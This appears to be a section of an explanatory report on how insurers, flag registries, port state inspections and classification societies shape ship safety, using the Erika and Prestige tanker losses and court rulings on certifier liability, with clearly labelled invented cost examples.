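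### When would the owner repair the ship?

Suppose the bulk carrier's repair costs $3 million, including survey fees and lost earnings. The owner is a company with no other ship and no mortgage, and it plans to scrap the ship in two years for the same price it would get now. If the ship stays in class, it would earn $6 million over those two years after insurance, or $3 million after the repair. Without class, the owner saves the cost of the repair but loses insurance cover and customers one by one. All the figures are invented except the average liability premium, which is explained below the table.

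| What the owner loses | Cost over two years | Remaining profit without class | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $0 | $6.0 million | Sail unclassed |
| Hull insurance | $0.2 million | $5.8 million | Sail unclassed |
| P&I cover | $0.1 million | $5.7 million | Sail unclassed |
| Normal freight rates, as cargo owners want a discount | $1.0 million | $4.7 million | Sail unclassed |
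| Charterers that vet ships | $1.2 million | $3.5 million | Sail unclassed |
| Access to ports | $3.5 million | $0 | Repair |

Losing hull insurance costs the owner little, because the $300,000 it saves in premiums offsets much of the $500,000 it expects in damage. The same is true of liability cover. Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026), a broker's review, puts the premiums of the International Group's clubs at $5,329 million for 1,483 million tons of owners' ships in 2024/25. That is about $3.59 a ton, or $108,000 a year for the bulk carrier, which is probably an overestimate because the total includes charterers' cover and some hull insurance. Over two years the owner saves about $200,000 in premiums and expects to pay $300,000 in claims. The ship could cause far more damage than that, but a company with one ship can go bankrupt and leave the victims uncompensated for the rest.

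Customers have more influence than insurers in this example. If losing the charterers that vet ships cost $1.8 million instead of $1.2 million, the remaining profit would be $2.9 million, and the owner would repair the ship even if every port stayed open to it. A bank that demanded repayment of a large loan could also force the decision earlier. If the repair cost more than $6 million, the owner would scrap the ship now, which would also remove the danger.

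In the earlier comparison's terms, the repair cost (C) is large and the insurance savings (I) are small, so the outcome depends on access to markets (M). But M is large here partly because of insurance, since the law bars uninsured ships from ports.

### Do insurers make ships safer?

If premiums closely followed a ship's condition, owners would save money by maintaining their ships, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The International Group's reinsurance charge depends on the type of ship. For 2026/27 the UK P&I Club lists rates of about $0.58 a ton for dry cargo ships and $1.02 for container ships, and it links changes in the rates to each type's claims. The bulk carrier would pay about $17,000 whether its steel was sound or corroded. Clubs set the rest of the premium owner by owner, and cargo insurers consider age and class. Age and class are rough guides to condition, since cargo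 on a well-kept bulk carrier of 20 can cost more to insure than cargo on a neglected one of nine. These figures don't show how much more an owner pays for a badly maintained ship than for a sound one of the same type and age.

Competition can also push prices below the cost of claims. Allen, who ran a marine claims consultancy, said in 1995 that London's hull insurers had suffered huge losses in the late 1980s and 1990. He blamed "suicidally low" premiums as well as substandard ships and complacent classification societies. Many insurers went bust or left the business. Those that remained raised many owners' premiums by 100 per cent or more. They offered some owners with old ships or poor claims records only restricted cover, or none. For a medium-sized bulk carrier, the part of each claim the owner had to pay might rise from $20,000 to $100,000.

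The insurers soon made money again, but that does not prove that higher premiums made ships safer. Allen partly credited the recovery to changes at IACS and to port inspections, and an insurer can also return to profit by charging more to cover the same unsafe ships.

In 1994 the underwriters drafted new standard terms that did not cover crew negligence, and reserved wider cover for their best clients. Brokers said nobody would buy insurance on those terms. Prices had begun to fall, and the underwriters backed down. The final 1995 terms still let them refuse some claims if an owner's onshore staff had been careless. Shipowners' associations, including one for Greek owners whose ships could carry 126 million tons, threatened to take their business elsewhere. Mondaq reported that the 2002 clauses dropped the reference to onshore staff.

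Competition is strong again. Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), a broker's report from September, described competition for new tonnage as at an all-time high and put the International Group clubs' combined underwriting loss for 2025–26 at $250 million. The clubs can afford such losses for a while, because their investments gained about $1.1 billion in the same year and their reserves reached some $6.8 billion. But a club that wants to grow has less reason to insist on an expensive repair if the owner can easily join another club.

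Defenders of the system can reply that refusing cover matters more than raising its price. In the example, doubling the liability premium would cost the owner about $0.2 million over two years, far too little to justify a $3 million repair, whereas a refusal that closes the ports would justify it. The history of the hull clauses also supports this reply. Underwriters gave up the terms on crew negligence and onshore staff, but they kept the class requirement in 1995 and 2002, and the Nordic insurers' clause of February 2026 includes it too. Most owners probably accept the requirement easily because the main safety convention already makes class hard to avoid.

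Refusal has a weakness, though, because insurers mostly rely on the society to decide which ships to refuse, and the society relies on what its surveyors see. In a 1978 English case that Allen quoted, a judge concluded that owners "do not go out of their way to point out defects" they don't intend to repair. Maritime Mutual's *Warranties, Classification and Statutory Requirements*, the rules of an insurer outside the International Group, obliges owners to carry out a society's recommendations immediately, even if the society allows more time. But unless somebody checks the ship, such a rule may only help the insurer reject a claim after an accident.

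The bulk carrier's owner may also have a cheaper option than the $3 million repair. If another society will class the ship as it is, and the flag state and insurers accept that society, the owner can get back everything listed in the table.

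## Flags of convenience and port inspections

The owner of the corroded bulk carrier still needs a flag state that will accept the more lenient classification society. The owner can choose one because international law lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships, and many countries register foreign-owned ships. Critics call such a registration a flag of convenience, because the owner has no real link with the country and usually wants lower costs or lighter rules.

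### What an open registry sells

Traditional maritime countries restrict who may fly their flags. Luo, Fan and Li describe the rules of the late 2000s in *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*. An American-flagged ship had to be at least half American-owned, with American officers and a crew that was at least 75 per cent American. China required an all-Chinese crew. Panama and Liberia, which run open registries, made no such demands. Owners who register there pay an entry fee and annual dues, and in return they can hire crew wherever wages are low, avoid taxes at home and sometimes hide their identity.

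Luo and colleagues distinguish open registries that would take virtually any ship, such as Panama and Liberia at the time, from those that set high standards for ships, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. They estimated how fees affected the choice among 13 flags for about 17,000 ships whose operators came from traditional maritime countries. A percentage cut in the entry fee was more than three times as effective at attracting ships as the same percentage cut in the annual fee. A registry that wants to grow quickly can therefore lower its entry fee.

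Panama began registering American-owned ships in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. In the 1970s, 21.6 per cent of the world's ships flew a flag other than that of their owner's or operator's country, and by 2008, 67 per cent did, according to Luo and colleagues. *Maritime and other transport*, updated in June 2026 by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, puts the five largest registries' share of world carrying capacity at 58 per cent. Liberia had 17.4 per cent and Panama 15.2 per cent at the start of 2025, and together with the Marshall Islands they had 46.5 per cent, UNCTAD figures show. Not every large registry is open, but the ten largest open ones alone hold 55 per cent of the world's tonnage, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping institute.

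### A weak flag with a weak certifier

Open registries depend heavily on classification societies to survey their ships, because many of the ships rarely or never visit the flag country. The owner chooses a society from the registry's list. A lenient society on a long list can issue both the class and the statutory certificates, but if the list is short and strict, an owner who wants that society has to change flag as well.

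Neither the registry nor the classification society has much financial reason to refuse the ship, since the registry would lose its annual due and the society its survey fees. Unless the flag state checks the society's work, as conscientious ones do, two sets of papers that look like independent assurances both rest on one person's visit to the ship. In 2012, the port inspectors of Europe and Canada began to publish a list on the societies' role. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) reports that the head of their secretariat connected the societies' work with the worst-performing flags.

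### How port state control works

Ports can inspect a foreign ship regardless of which flag or classification society its owner chose. Eight North Sea states agreed in The Hague in 1978 to check foreign ships in their ports. In 1982 a larger group signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). It now has 27 active members, mostly European states plus Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

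Members of the Paris MoU used to promise to inspect a quarter of the ships that called at their ports. The Paris MoU dropped this quota in 2011, explaining that it burdened good ships with inspections every six months. Since then, a shared database has given every ship a risk profile before it arrives. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) lists the seven factors used: the ship's type, age, flag, certifying society, operator's record, and its deficiencies (any rule breaches an inspector records) and detentions in the past 36 months. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, standard-risk ships about once a year, and low-risk ships every two to three years.

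An inspector who finds a minor deficiency gives the crew a deadline to fix it. If a deficiency clearly endangers the ship, its crew or the sea, the inspector either detains the ship until the owner has fixed the problem or lets it sail to a named repair yard. The result goes into a public database under the ship's name, where charterers and insurers can read it.

The last step is to ban the ship from every port in the region. A ship can be banned for leaving port while under detention, for failing to go to the repair yard, or for being detained too many times. A ship under one of the worst-rated flags is banned after three detentions within three years, and a ship under a middle-rated flag after three within two years. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later bans last longer.

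In 2025 the members carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They banned 19 ships, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Of the 45 bans in those three years, 33 followed repeated detentions and 11 followed a failure to reach the repair yard. The detention rate rose from 2.99 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent in 2025. The Paris MoU found no particular type of deficiency behind the increase.

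### How the lists make a poor choice costly

Every year the Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists using three years of results. It takes 7 per cent as the acceptable detention rate (p) and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

Black list: more than Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)) detentions

White list: fewer than Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)) detentions

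Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A detention rate of 7 per cent would mean about 401 detentions, and allowing about 32 either way for chance gives limits of 369 and 433. Panama had 338, which is below the lower limit, so it made the white list. A flag with only 100 inspections would need two detentions or fewer to make the list, a rate of at most 2 per cent, whereas Panama could have made it with a rate of about 6.4 per cent. The formula therefore makes it harder to show that a small registry is either good or bad.

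| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

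A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the International Maritime Organization has audited its flag state. If a registry drops to the grey list, all its owners lose the chance of fewer inspections, including those with excellent ships. A registry with 5,000 ships therefore has many customers who want it to remove the bad ships.

The Paris MoU ranks the societies in a similar way. It counts only detentions for which inspectors hold the society partly responsible, for example because its surveyor should have seen the corrosion, and uses a benchmark of 2 per cent. DNV, one of the largest societies, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections from 2023 to 2025, or 0.14 per cent. The smallest societies, which the Paris MoU groups together, had 35 in 342, or 10 per cent. A black-listed flag and a low-rated society each add to a ship's risk score.

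Whether port inspections would make the bulk carrier's owner repair the steel depends on how often they happen and how much a detention costs. Suppose the lenient society passes the ship, and inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding the corrosion on each visit. A detention would force the owner to make the $3 million repair anyway and cost another $0.5 million in delay. With four inspections in two years, the chance of getting caught is 68 per cent (1 − 0.75⁴). The expected cost of taking the risk is about $2.4 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the owner takes it. If delay and lost customers cost $1.5 million instead, the expected cost rises to about $3.1 million and the owner repairs the ship first. With only two inspections, the owner would take the risk even at that higher detention cost.

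These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general weakness of detention. If the penalty for being caught is mostly having to make a repair that was already due, the owner loses little by waiting. The rest of the deterrent has to come from the ship's delay in port, publicity and the threat of a ban.

### Do ships change flag to avoid inspectors?

Since flag and classification society both count in the risk profile, an owner might change them to lower the score. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) followed 7,500 ships over six years of inspections. It used a bivariate probit model to estimate the chances of changing flag and changing society together, because unrecorded features of a ship may affect both. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or society, and so were ships that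 had changed before.

This fits the suspicion that owners switch flags or classification societies to avoid inspectors, but it could also be because worn ships are sold often and a buyer may register its whole fleet under one flag and one society. The model can show that ships in poor condition switch more often, which is useful for targeting inspections, but not that inspections caused the switches.

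A new flag also improves only the part of a ship's score under the Paris system that depends on the flag. The ship keeps the same identification number until it is scrapped, and its past detentions stay with it. Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, sees a larger effect in the case of the *Pan Jasmine*, a bulk carrier that US authorities expelled in 2021 after they found wood-boring insects in its packing timber. Within months the ship had a new name and flag, and the group writes that this effectively wiped its record clean.

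### Do inspections make ships safer?

Ships generally do better when they are inspected again. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,080 Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001, which found that deficiencies fell by 63 per cent across 874 repeat inspections.

Inspections may not have caused all of the fall. Port states pick ships that look bad, and some of these were in unusually poor condition at the time, so their next result would have improved anyway. Owners may scrap the worst ships or move them to another region before a second inspection. An inspector who finds the old defects repaired may also look less hard for new ones. A clean estimate would require a comparison with similar ships randomly exempted from inspection, and port states have good reasons not to exempt ships at random.

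Mejia and colleagues studied which defects recur. They used 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009, of which 28,330 could be matched with an earlier inspection. A ship with a fire or safety equipment deficiency at its previous inspection was 16.9 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, after allowing for its age, type and other traits. For structural deficiencies the figure was 15.7 points. Paperwork problems persisted much less. So owners tend to correct what is cheap to correct, while faults such as rusty holds on a bulk carrier persist. Some of this persistence may come from poor management that the data did not record, rather than from a specific defect left unrepaired.

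The evidence on accidents is thinner. In a set of 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents, inspections had a measurable effect on the chance of a very serious accident but not on that of lesser ones. Detention is also a doubtful measure of danger. In *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, Heij and Knapp (2019) found a very low correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. Safety depends on the captain's care and the crew's fatigue as well as on the ship's equipment and papers. In *Ship inspection strategies*, Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) had concluded from more than 400,000 ship arrivals that port states could improve safety considerably by choosing which ships to inspect according to accident risk.

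Insurers have found detentions more informative. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports a 2018 study by the Nordic marine insurers of ships under 10,000 gross tons. Ships detained in the previous three years suffered total losses at seven to nine times the rate of the others. This result is narrower, since it covers only small ships and total losses, and small ships include many old coasters that are likely both to fail inspections and to sink. It supports charging recently detained small ships more for insurance, but it can't show that detention made them safer.

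The Tokyo MoU, Asia's equivalent of the Paris MoU, made 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. It regards a falling accident rate, and the strong correlation of that rate with detentions, as proof that inspection works. This goes further than the evidence allows, because newer ships, better navigation equipment and tighter construction rules could have reduced accidents over the same years. The Tokyo MoU itself reports that the number of under-performing ships has risen for three years running.

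### Did open registries start a race to the bottom?

Ship registries earn fees from ships, and owners can move to another registry, so each registry has a reason to set looser requirements than its competitors. Luo and colleagues report that average yearly loss rates from 1998 to 2007 were 0.135 per cent in open-registry fleets and 0.087 per cent in others. In their statistical model of about 35,600 ships with operators from traditional maritime countries, operators were about 0.7 percentage points more likely to choose a foreign flag for each year of a ship's age. They were less likely to choose one if their own country already enforced the rules loosely.

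However, the loss rates are not adjusted for the type, age or trade of the ships, and other results in the same study point the opposite way. Among these operators, ships classed by most of the large IACS societies were more likely to fly a foreign flag than ships outside IACS. For the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, the difference was 41 percentage points. The owners of these ships probably wanted cheaper crews and lower taxes, since an owner hoping to neglect a ship would be unlikely to pay for a strict certifier. These operators also preferred flags with lower loss rates. Operators based in open-registry countries, by contrast, tended to register their poorer ships abroad.

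The big open registries have since improved a great deal. In 1999 ships from Malta, Cyprus, Panama, Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines accounted for 62 of Britain's 129 detentions, according to MarineLink's *Malta One Of Five Flags Responsible For Half U.K. Ship Detentions*. Malta and Cyprus are now comfortably on the white list. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the shipowners' trade association gives the five largest open registries no more than one bad mark each out of a possible 19. The association's members use these flags, so its ratings call for some caution, but the port inspectors' figures are consistent with them.

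Reputation only partly explains the cases of Malta and Cyprus. Both wanted to join the European Union, which gave the European Commission leverage over them. After the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* sank, the Commission promised to use the accession talks to make both countries tighten their standards.

Panama is a better test. It moved from the Paris MoU's grey list back to the white list in July 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*). Before that, it had removed suspect ships and set age limits. According to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, Panama had found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70 per cent of its detentions. Its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent. Panama gave up fees to get rid of old ships, which is not racing to the bottom, but it was also under pressure over tankers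 carrying sanctioned oil, and some owners may have left because of the grey listing.

Some rejected ships move to weaker registries or sail under false flags. The ten flags on the current black list accounted for about 5 per cent of Paris inspections from 2023 to 2025 but about 20 per cent of detentions. Inspectors visit such ships more often, which raises the first figure, and the ships they choose may be worse than the rest of the flag's fleet, which would raise the second. Still, the gap is wide. The race to the bottom looks real among small registries, which have little reputation to lose and can survive on a few hundred ships that other registries don't want. Port inspection has largely stopped it among large registries, because their customers need access to European ports.

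### Ports that look less closely

Ports compete as well. A detained ship takes up a berth and annoys the company that brought it, which may send its next cargo to a rival port nearby. The shared database and common risk profile make it harder for a member to skip inspections, since other members can see which ships were due for one. They do less to control how thoroughly inspectors check a ship once aboard.

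Inspection results differ by country. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) studied 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 and found significant differences between member states in how often inspectors recorded deficiencies and detained ships. *La détention des navires par les Etats du Port* (Cariou and Wolff, 2010) found that detention varied with the inspecting country even after accounting for the ships' characteristics. Neither result proves that a port was lenient to win business, since inspectors' training also differs and some ports have too few inspectors.

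Comparing whole regions is even harder. Black Sea members detained ships in 6.78 per cent of inspections in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, compared with 4.18 per cent under the Paris MoU. The higher rate could mean stricter inspectors or worse ships. TradeWinds reports that Sabine Knapp, co-author of the detention studies above, thinks risky ships are displaced to the Indian Ocean and inspection standards vary between regions. If Knapp is right, part of the improvement in European ports comes from risky ships going elsewhere.

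The bulk carrier's owner could therefore stop carrying grain to Europe and look for cargoes between ports with fewer or less thorough inspectors. The owner would probably earn less, and the decision would depend on how much less. Some ships avoid inspection without moving elsewhere. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at any port, where its inspectors would normally board them.

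## The Erika, the Prestige and changes of classification society

The owner of the corroded bulk carrier could keep the ship's flag and its European trade if another respected society would class the ship in its current condition. IACS members have an agreement meant to prevent this. The agreement was already in force when the tanker *Erika* changed society in 1998, but the *Erika* still broke in two 18 months later. In 2002 the *Prestige*, another old tanker in class with an IACS member, also broke in two.

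### How the Erika stayed in class

The *Erika* was 24 years old. It had sailed under three flags of convenience and eight names, with four managers, according to the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's commission on accidents at sea. Four IACS members had classed it in turn: Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) from 1980, Bureau Veritas from 1993 and the Italian society RINA from June 1998. Two Liberian companies controlled the Maltese company that owned the ship, and the commission could not establish with certainty who was behind them.

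In the early 1990s the ship's No. 2 wing tanks, one on each side forward of the middle, switched from carrying oil to seawater ballast. Salt water and damp air corrode bare steel quickly, and heated oil in the next tank makes the corrosion worse. Surveyors noticed it several times.

| Date and place | Society | What its surveyors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997, Ravenna | Bureau Veritas | No. 2 tanks in unacceptable condition, with steel up to 19% thinner | Several frames needed new upper parts |
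| February 1998, Aliaga | RINA, before accepting the ship | Holes in the deck and cracked frames; surveyors could not inspect one of the two tanks | RINA refused class without major repairs, and the manager put off the move |
| June–August 1998, Bijela | RINA | Deck frames in the No. 2 tanks up to 27% thinner | The shipyard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, and RINA gave the ship its highest class |
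| November 1999, Augusta | RINA | Thinning deck supports, which nobody measured, and a corroded ladder | RINA asked for measurements by the end of January 2000 and left the ship in class |

RINA rejected the ship before accepting it on condition of repairs, so this was not a simple case of certifier shopping. But the ship changed society just as its five-yearly survey, the most demanding kind, fell due. A society that had never classed the ship therefore had to judge how much steel to replace, with little time to prepare. In places the shipyard replaced 16 mm deck plates with 12 mm ones. RINA's surveyor was not always present, and its head office received the thickness measurements for analysis only in September, when the ship was already back in service. A sister ship needed 650 tonnes of new steel and other parts at its own five-yearly survey in 2000.

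Other inspectors did not examine the structure of the *Erika*'s ballast tanks, which are hard to enter while a ship is handling cargo. Port officers had detained the ship twice since 1996, and oil companies inspected it seven times in its last year, but they relied on the captains' statements and the class records. RINA had also issued the ship's statutory certificates on Malta's behalf and certified the safety management of its manager, Panship. In August 1999 RINA found serious failings at Panship and recommended that Malta suspend the company's certificate, but Malta did not act.

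The *Erika* left Dunkirk on 8 December 1999 with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Three days later, in a storm in the Bay of Biscay, the wall between a full cargo tank and the almost empty No. 2 starboard tank cracked, and oil flowed into the second. The frames the wall had helped support began to buckle, and then the ship's side cracked. At about six the next morning the side plating tore away, and two hours later the ship broke in two. Rescuers saved all 26 crew. The Malta Independent's *Maltese Official among 19 charged with 'Erika' disaster* (2004) put the spill at 15,000 tonnes along 400 kilometres of coast and reported a judge's estimate of €450 million in damage.

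The commission's engineers put the 1998 measurements into a computer model of the hull. At the weaker of the two sections they checked, the deck exceeded the IACS minimum by 3.4 per cent, and the storm's forces were within the limits as long as every joint was sound. But average thickness is a poor guide to deep pits a few centimetres wide or welds that have rusted through. RINA's contractor had measured some 7,000 points, which the commission thought too few for a ship of that size.

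RINA instead blamed a crack low in the hull that people had misjudged and mishandled over the ship's last 18 hours, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. The French commission thought that by then nothing could have saved the ship. ITIC's *ERIKA*, a note from a professional liability insurer, says that experts appointed by the French courts also called the loss the inevitable result of corrosion in the No. 2 tanks. Malta's inquiry, which had no obvious reason to embarrass its own registry, found corrosion a significant factor too, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika*. RINA's account therefore has little outside support. Its surveyor had seen signs of the corrosion three weeks before the loss and had given the owner two months to measure it.

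### The Prestige

The *Prestige* was 26 years old, flew the Bahamian flag and belonged to a Liberian company with Greek managers. ABS had approved major repairs to it in 1996 and 2001, so a recent change of society does not explain how it got its certificate. On 13 November 2002 a large wave hit the ship off north-west Spain, and the side of an empty starboard tank gave way. Spain refused to let it shelter near the coast and ordered it out to sea, where it sank on 19 November. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* puts the spill at 64,000 tons.

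The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) lists corrosion, metal fatigue, knocks from other ships and stresses from welding new steel to old as possible causes, but could not establish a single one. In 2001 repairers had replaced a great deal of corroded steel in the tank that failed, including parts that others had renewed in 1996. Nobody recorded how thin the discarded steel was, so the investigators could not work out how fast the tank had been corroding.

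The tank also fell outside the yearly inspections, which were required for ballast tanks without a protective coating but not for cargo tanks. It was uncoated and had long carried clean ballast water, but it counted as a cargo tank. It carried cargo only once after the ship's loading manual changed in March 2001. The ABS surveyor who visited in May 2002 therefore had no duty to enter it.

The surveyor did miss a different check, the yearly inspection of ballast tanks next to heated cargo, which IACS had required since July 2001. That combination had weakened the *Erika*. He recorded that the *Prestige* had no cargo heating, perhaps because he and the captain misunderstood each other, and he entered no ballast tanks at all. The Bahamas Maritime Authority saw no significant link between this mistake and the loss, since the hull probably failed first in the tank he did not have to inspect.

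The Bahamas' investigation of the Prestige concluded that ABS had carried out the surveys properly, apart from some discrepancies. IACS auditors agreed, after an audit attended by observers from the European Commission and others. Both bodies had an interest in the outcome, because the Bahamas had relied on ABS's work and ABS is an IACS member. If they were right, the case is more worrying for certification than a careless survey would be, because it shows that a society could follow its rules almost exactly and still certify a ship that failed 18 months after a major overhaul.

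### The owner pays and can leave

De Bruyne points out that the threat of certifier shopping puts the most pressure on a society when the owner has a large fleet. Suppose a society earns $40,000 a year from each ship and an owner has 20 ships. If the society insists on an expensive repair to one of them, it risks losing $800,000 a year to a rival. The society earns nothing extra if the repair prevents a spill.

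This may not corrupt the big societies. Bureau Veritas had 400,000 clients and revenue of €4.55 billion in 2016, so no single shipowner could matter much to it. De Bruyne also cites research which found that credit-rating agencies don't produce flawed ratings just because the companies they rate pay them. But Bureau Veritas earns much of its revenue outside shipping, and a local office with a few large customers may feel more pressure than one would expect from the group's accounts.

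### What IACS did, and how a ship can leave

IACS has tried to remove the reward for leniency. Its quality scheme sets common requirements for members' procedures and for the training of their surveyors. Auditors visit head offices and local offices and watch surveys in progress. IACS used its own auditors at first and later brought in outside ones. The heaviest penalty is loss of membership. The Polish Register of Shipping lost its membership in 2000, after the bulk carrier *Leader L* sank, and did not regain it until 2011.

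The other measure is the Transfer of Class Agreement. When a ship moves between members, the old society must tell the new one which surveys and repairs are outstanding. The new society can't issue a certificate until the owner has dealt with everything overdue. Repairs that are not yet due keep their original deadlines. The bulk carrier's owner has already missed the deadline for the corroded steel, so any IACS member would require the same $3 million repair.

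The agreement transfers only the demands that the first society has written down. An owner who expects a harsh survey can change societies shortly before it, when nothing is overdue, and let the new society decide what needs repair. The *Erika* changed societies at such a point, though nobody has proved that its manager timed the change for that reason. The new society may also know too little about the ship. In November 1999, an oil company's inspector found that drawings required for the transfer were still missing from the *Erika*. CPEM recommended that the old society hand over its complete file.

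The agreement also binds only IACS members. The bulk carrier's owner can apply to a society outside the association, which has no duty under the agreement to ask about the missed repair or insist on it. The owner would still need a flag state, insurers and charterers that accept the new certificate. IACS has therefore made it harder to avoid a repair, but it can't stop an owner from moving a ship to a non-member society.

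### Recognition by the European Union

The EU went further and made access to part of the market conditional on a society's performance. Under Regulation 391/2009, a member state may delegate statutory surveys only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. To qualify, a society must have enough experience and staff, not be controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders, and not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years.

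The regulation also turned the main rules on transfers into law. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, as the French commission had recommended. The new society must wait until all overdue surveys and repairs are done. Recognised societies had to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems.

The Commission can fine a society for serious or repeated failings. Fines and periodic penalties together cannot exceed 5 per cent of the society's average yearly turnover from work the regulation covers. A society with €300 million of such turnover could pay at most €15 million, a small sum beside the cost of a large oil spill. The Commission can also withdraw recognition if the failings pose an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. Losing recognition would harm the society far more than a fine, because it could no longer do statutory work for Malta,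 Greece, Cyprus or any other EU flag.

Withdrawal is a severe penalty for a large society and would disrupt every owner who relies on its certificates, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. A society that never wanted EU flags as clients has nothing to lose from either penalty. The ships it certifies may still call at European ports, where officers treat them as riskier.

### Do certifiers pay for bad certificates?

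Classification societies would have a direct reason to be strict if they had to pay for the damage after a careless survey, but courts have seldom made them pay.

In *The Nicholas H* (1995), Britain's House of Lords heard a case about a ship whose hull had cracked while it was carrying metal ores across the Atlantic. A surveyor from the classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first called for permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the ship and putting it in dry dock. The shipowner objected, and the surveyor accepted temporary welding instead. The welds cracked soon after the ship sailed, and it sank within about a week. The cargo was worth about $6 million, but the cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner because the law limited the shipowner's liability. They sued the classification society for the rest.

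The Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and still rejected the claim, by four votes to one. They held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to make the society liable to cargo owners. International rules already divided the risk between cargo owners and shipowners, and a new defendant would upset that balance and add another layer of insurance. They also reasoned that societies work for the safety of everyone at sea, and that fear of lawsuits might make them avoid difficult ships. The case concerned lost property, and De Bruyne thinks an English court might decide differently if people died, because in 1998 the Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to sue an aircraft inspector.

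In 2004 the Dutch Supreme Court also ruled for a society that had certified a river vessel with a corroded bottom. The vessel had capsized and damaged a dredging installation. The court held that the inspection rules existed to protect safety in general, not the financial interests of the installation's owner.

Spain sued ABS in New York over the *Prestige* and sought about $1 billion. In 2010 the trial judge found that under American maritime law a classification society owed coastal states no duty to avoid reckless conduct, and declined to create one. The appeals court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that, even if such a duty existed, Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. The decision left open whether a coastal state with better evidence could win.

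RINA did worse in France, where a Paris criminal court convicted it of pollution in 2008, along with the oil company Total and the men behind the *Erika*'s owner and manager. The court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate after an inspection well below professional standards. It fined RINA €175,000 and made the four defendants jointly liable for about €192 million in damages, which an appeal court raised to about €200 million. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the conviction in 2012. Total had by then paid most of the victims, so the case does not show whether a classification society could survive paying that much alone.

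RINA had also claimed immunity. A state is generally immune from lawsuits in another country's courts over its official acts, and RINA argued that it had acted for Malta. De Bruyne traces this claim through the French courts. The trial court rejected it because RINA had inspected the ship in the owner's interest. The appeal court thought that immunity could cover even class certificates, since the treaties make statutory certificates depend on class rules. But it held that RINA had waived its immunity by taking part in the case. The Court of Cassation relied on the same waiver and did not decide whether classification societies are immune in general.

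In 2012 a court in Genoa accepted that RINA was immune from a $132 million suit by relatives of people who died on the ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*. The court reasoned that the certificates were public acts for Panama, the flag state, and that separating classification from statutory work was arbitrary because a ship needs both to sail.

Later rulings limited the societies' immunity. In 2019 the French Court of Cassation refused ABS immunity in France's own suit over the *Prestige*, because classing a ship is a private service that can be separated from statutory certification. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in another suit over the same ferry, that immunity does not protect a society that has not used public powers. RINA had made technical checks for a fee under a private contract, and if it withdrew a certificate, the law, not RINA, stopped the ship from sailing. Italy's highest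 court then refused RINA immunity as well. These decisions let victims sue, but victims must still prove that the society was at fault and owed them a duty.

Directive 2009/15 gives EU flag states a separate claim. If a court orders a state to compensate victims of an accident, the state can recover the money from the society responsible. The society's liability is unlimited if it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. For lesser faults, a state may cap that liability, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. De Bruyne objects that the directive leaves "gross negligence" and "reckless" undefined and gives victims no claim of their own.

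### Would liability make certifiers careful?

Suppose an extra day inspecting a ship's tanks costs a classification society $20,000 and lowers the chance of a $200 million spill by 1 in 5,000. The inspection is worth making because it prevents $40,000 of expected damage. A society that never pays for spills has no financial reason to make it, apart from protecting its reputation. A society liable for all the damage would spend $20,000 to save an expected $40,000. If its liability were capped at $4 million, it would save only $800 and skip the inspection. In this example, the extra day pays for itself only if the society's liability is at least $100 million.

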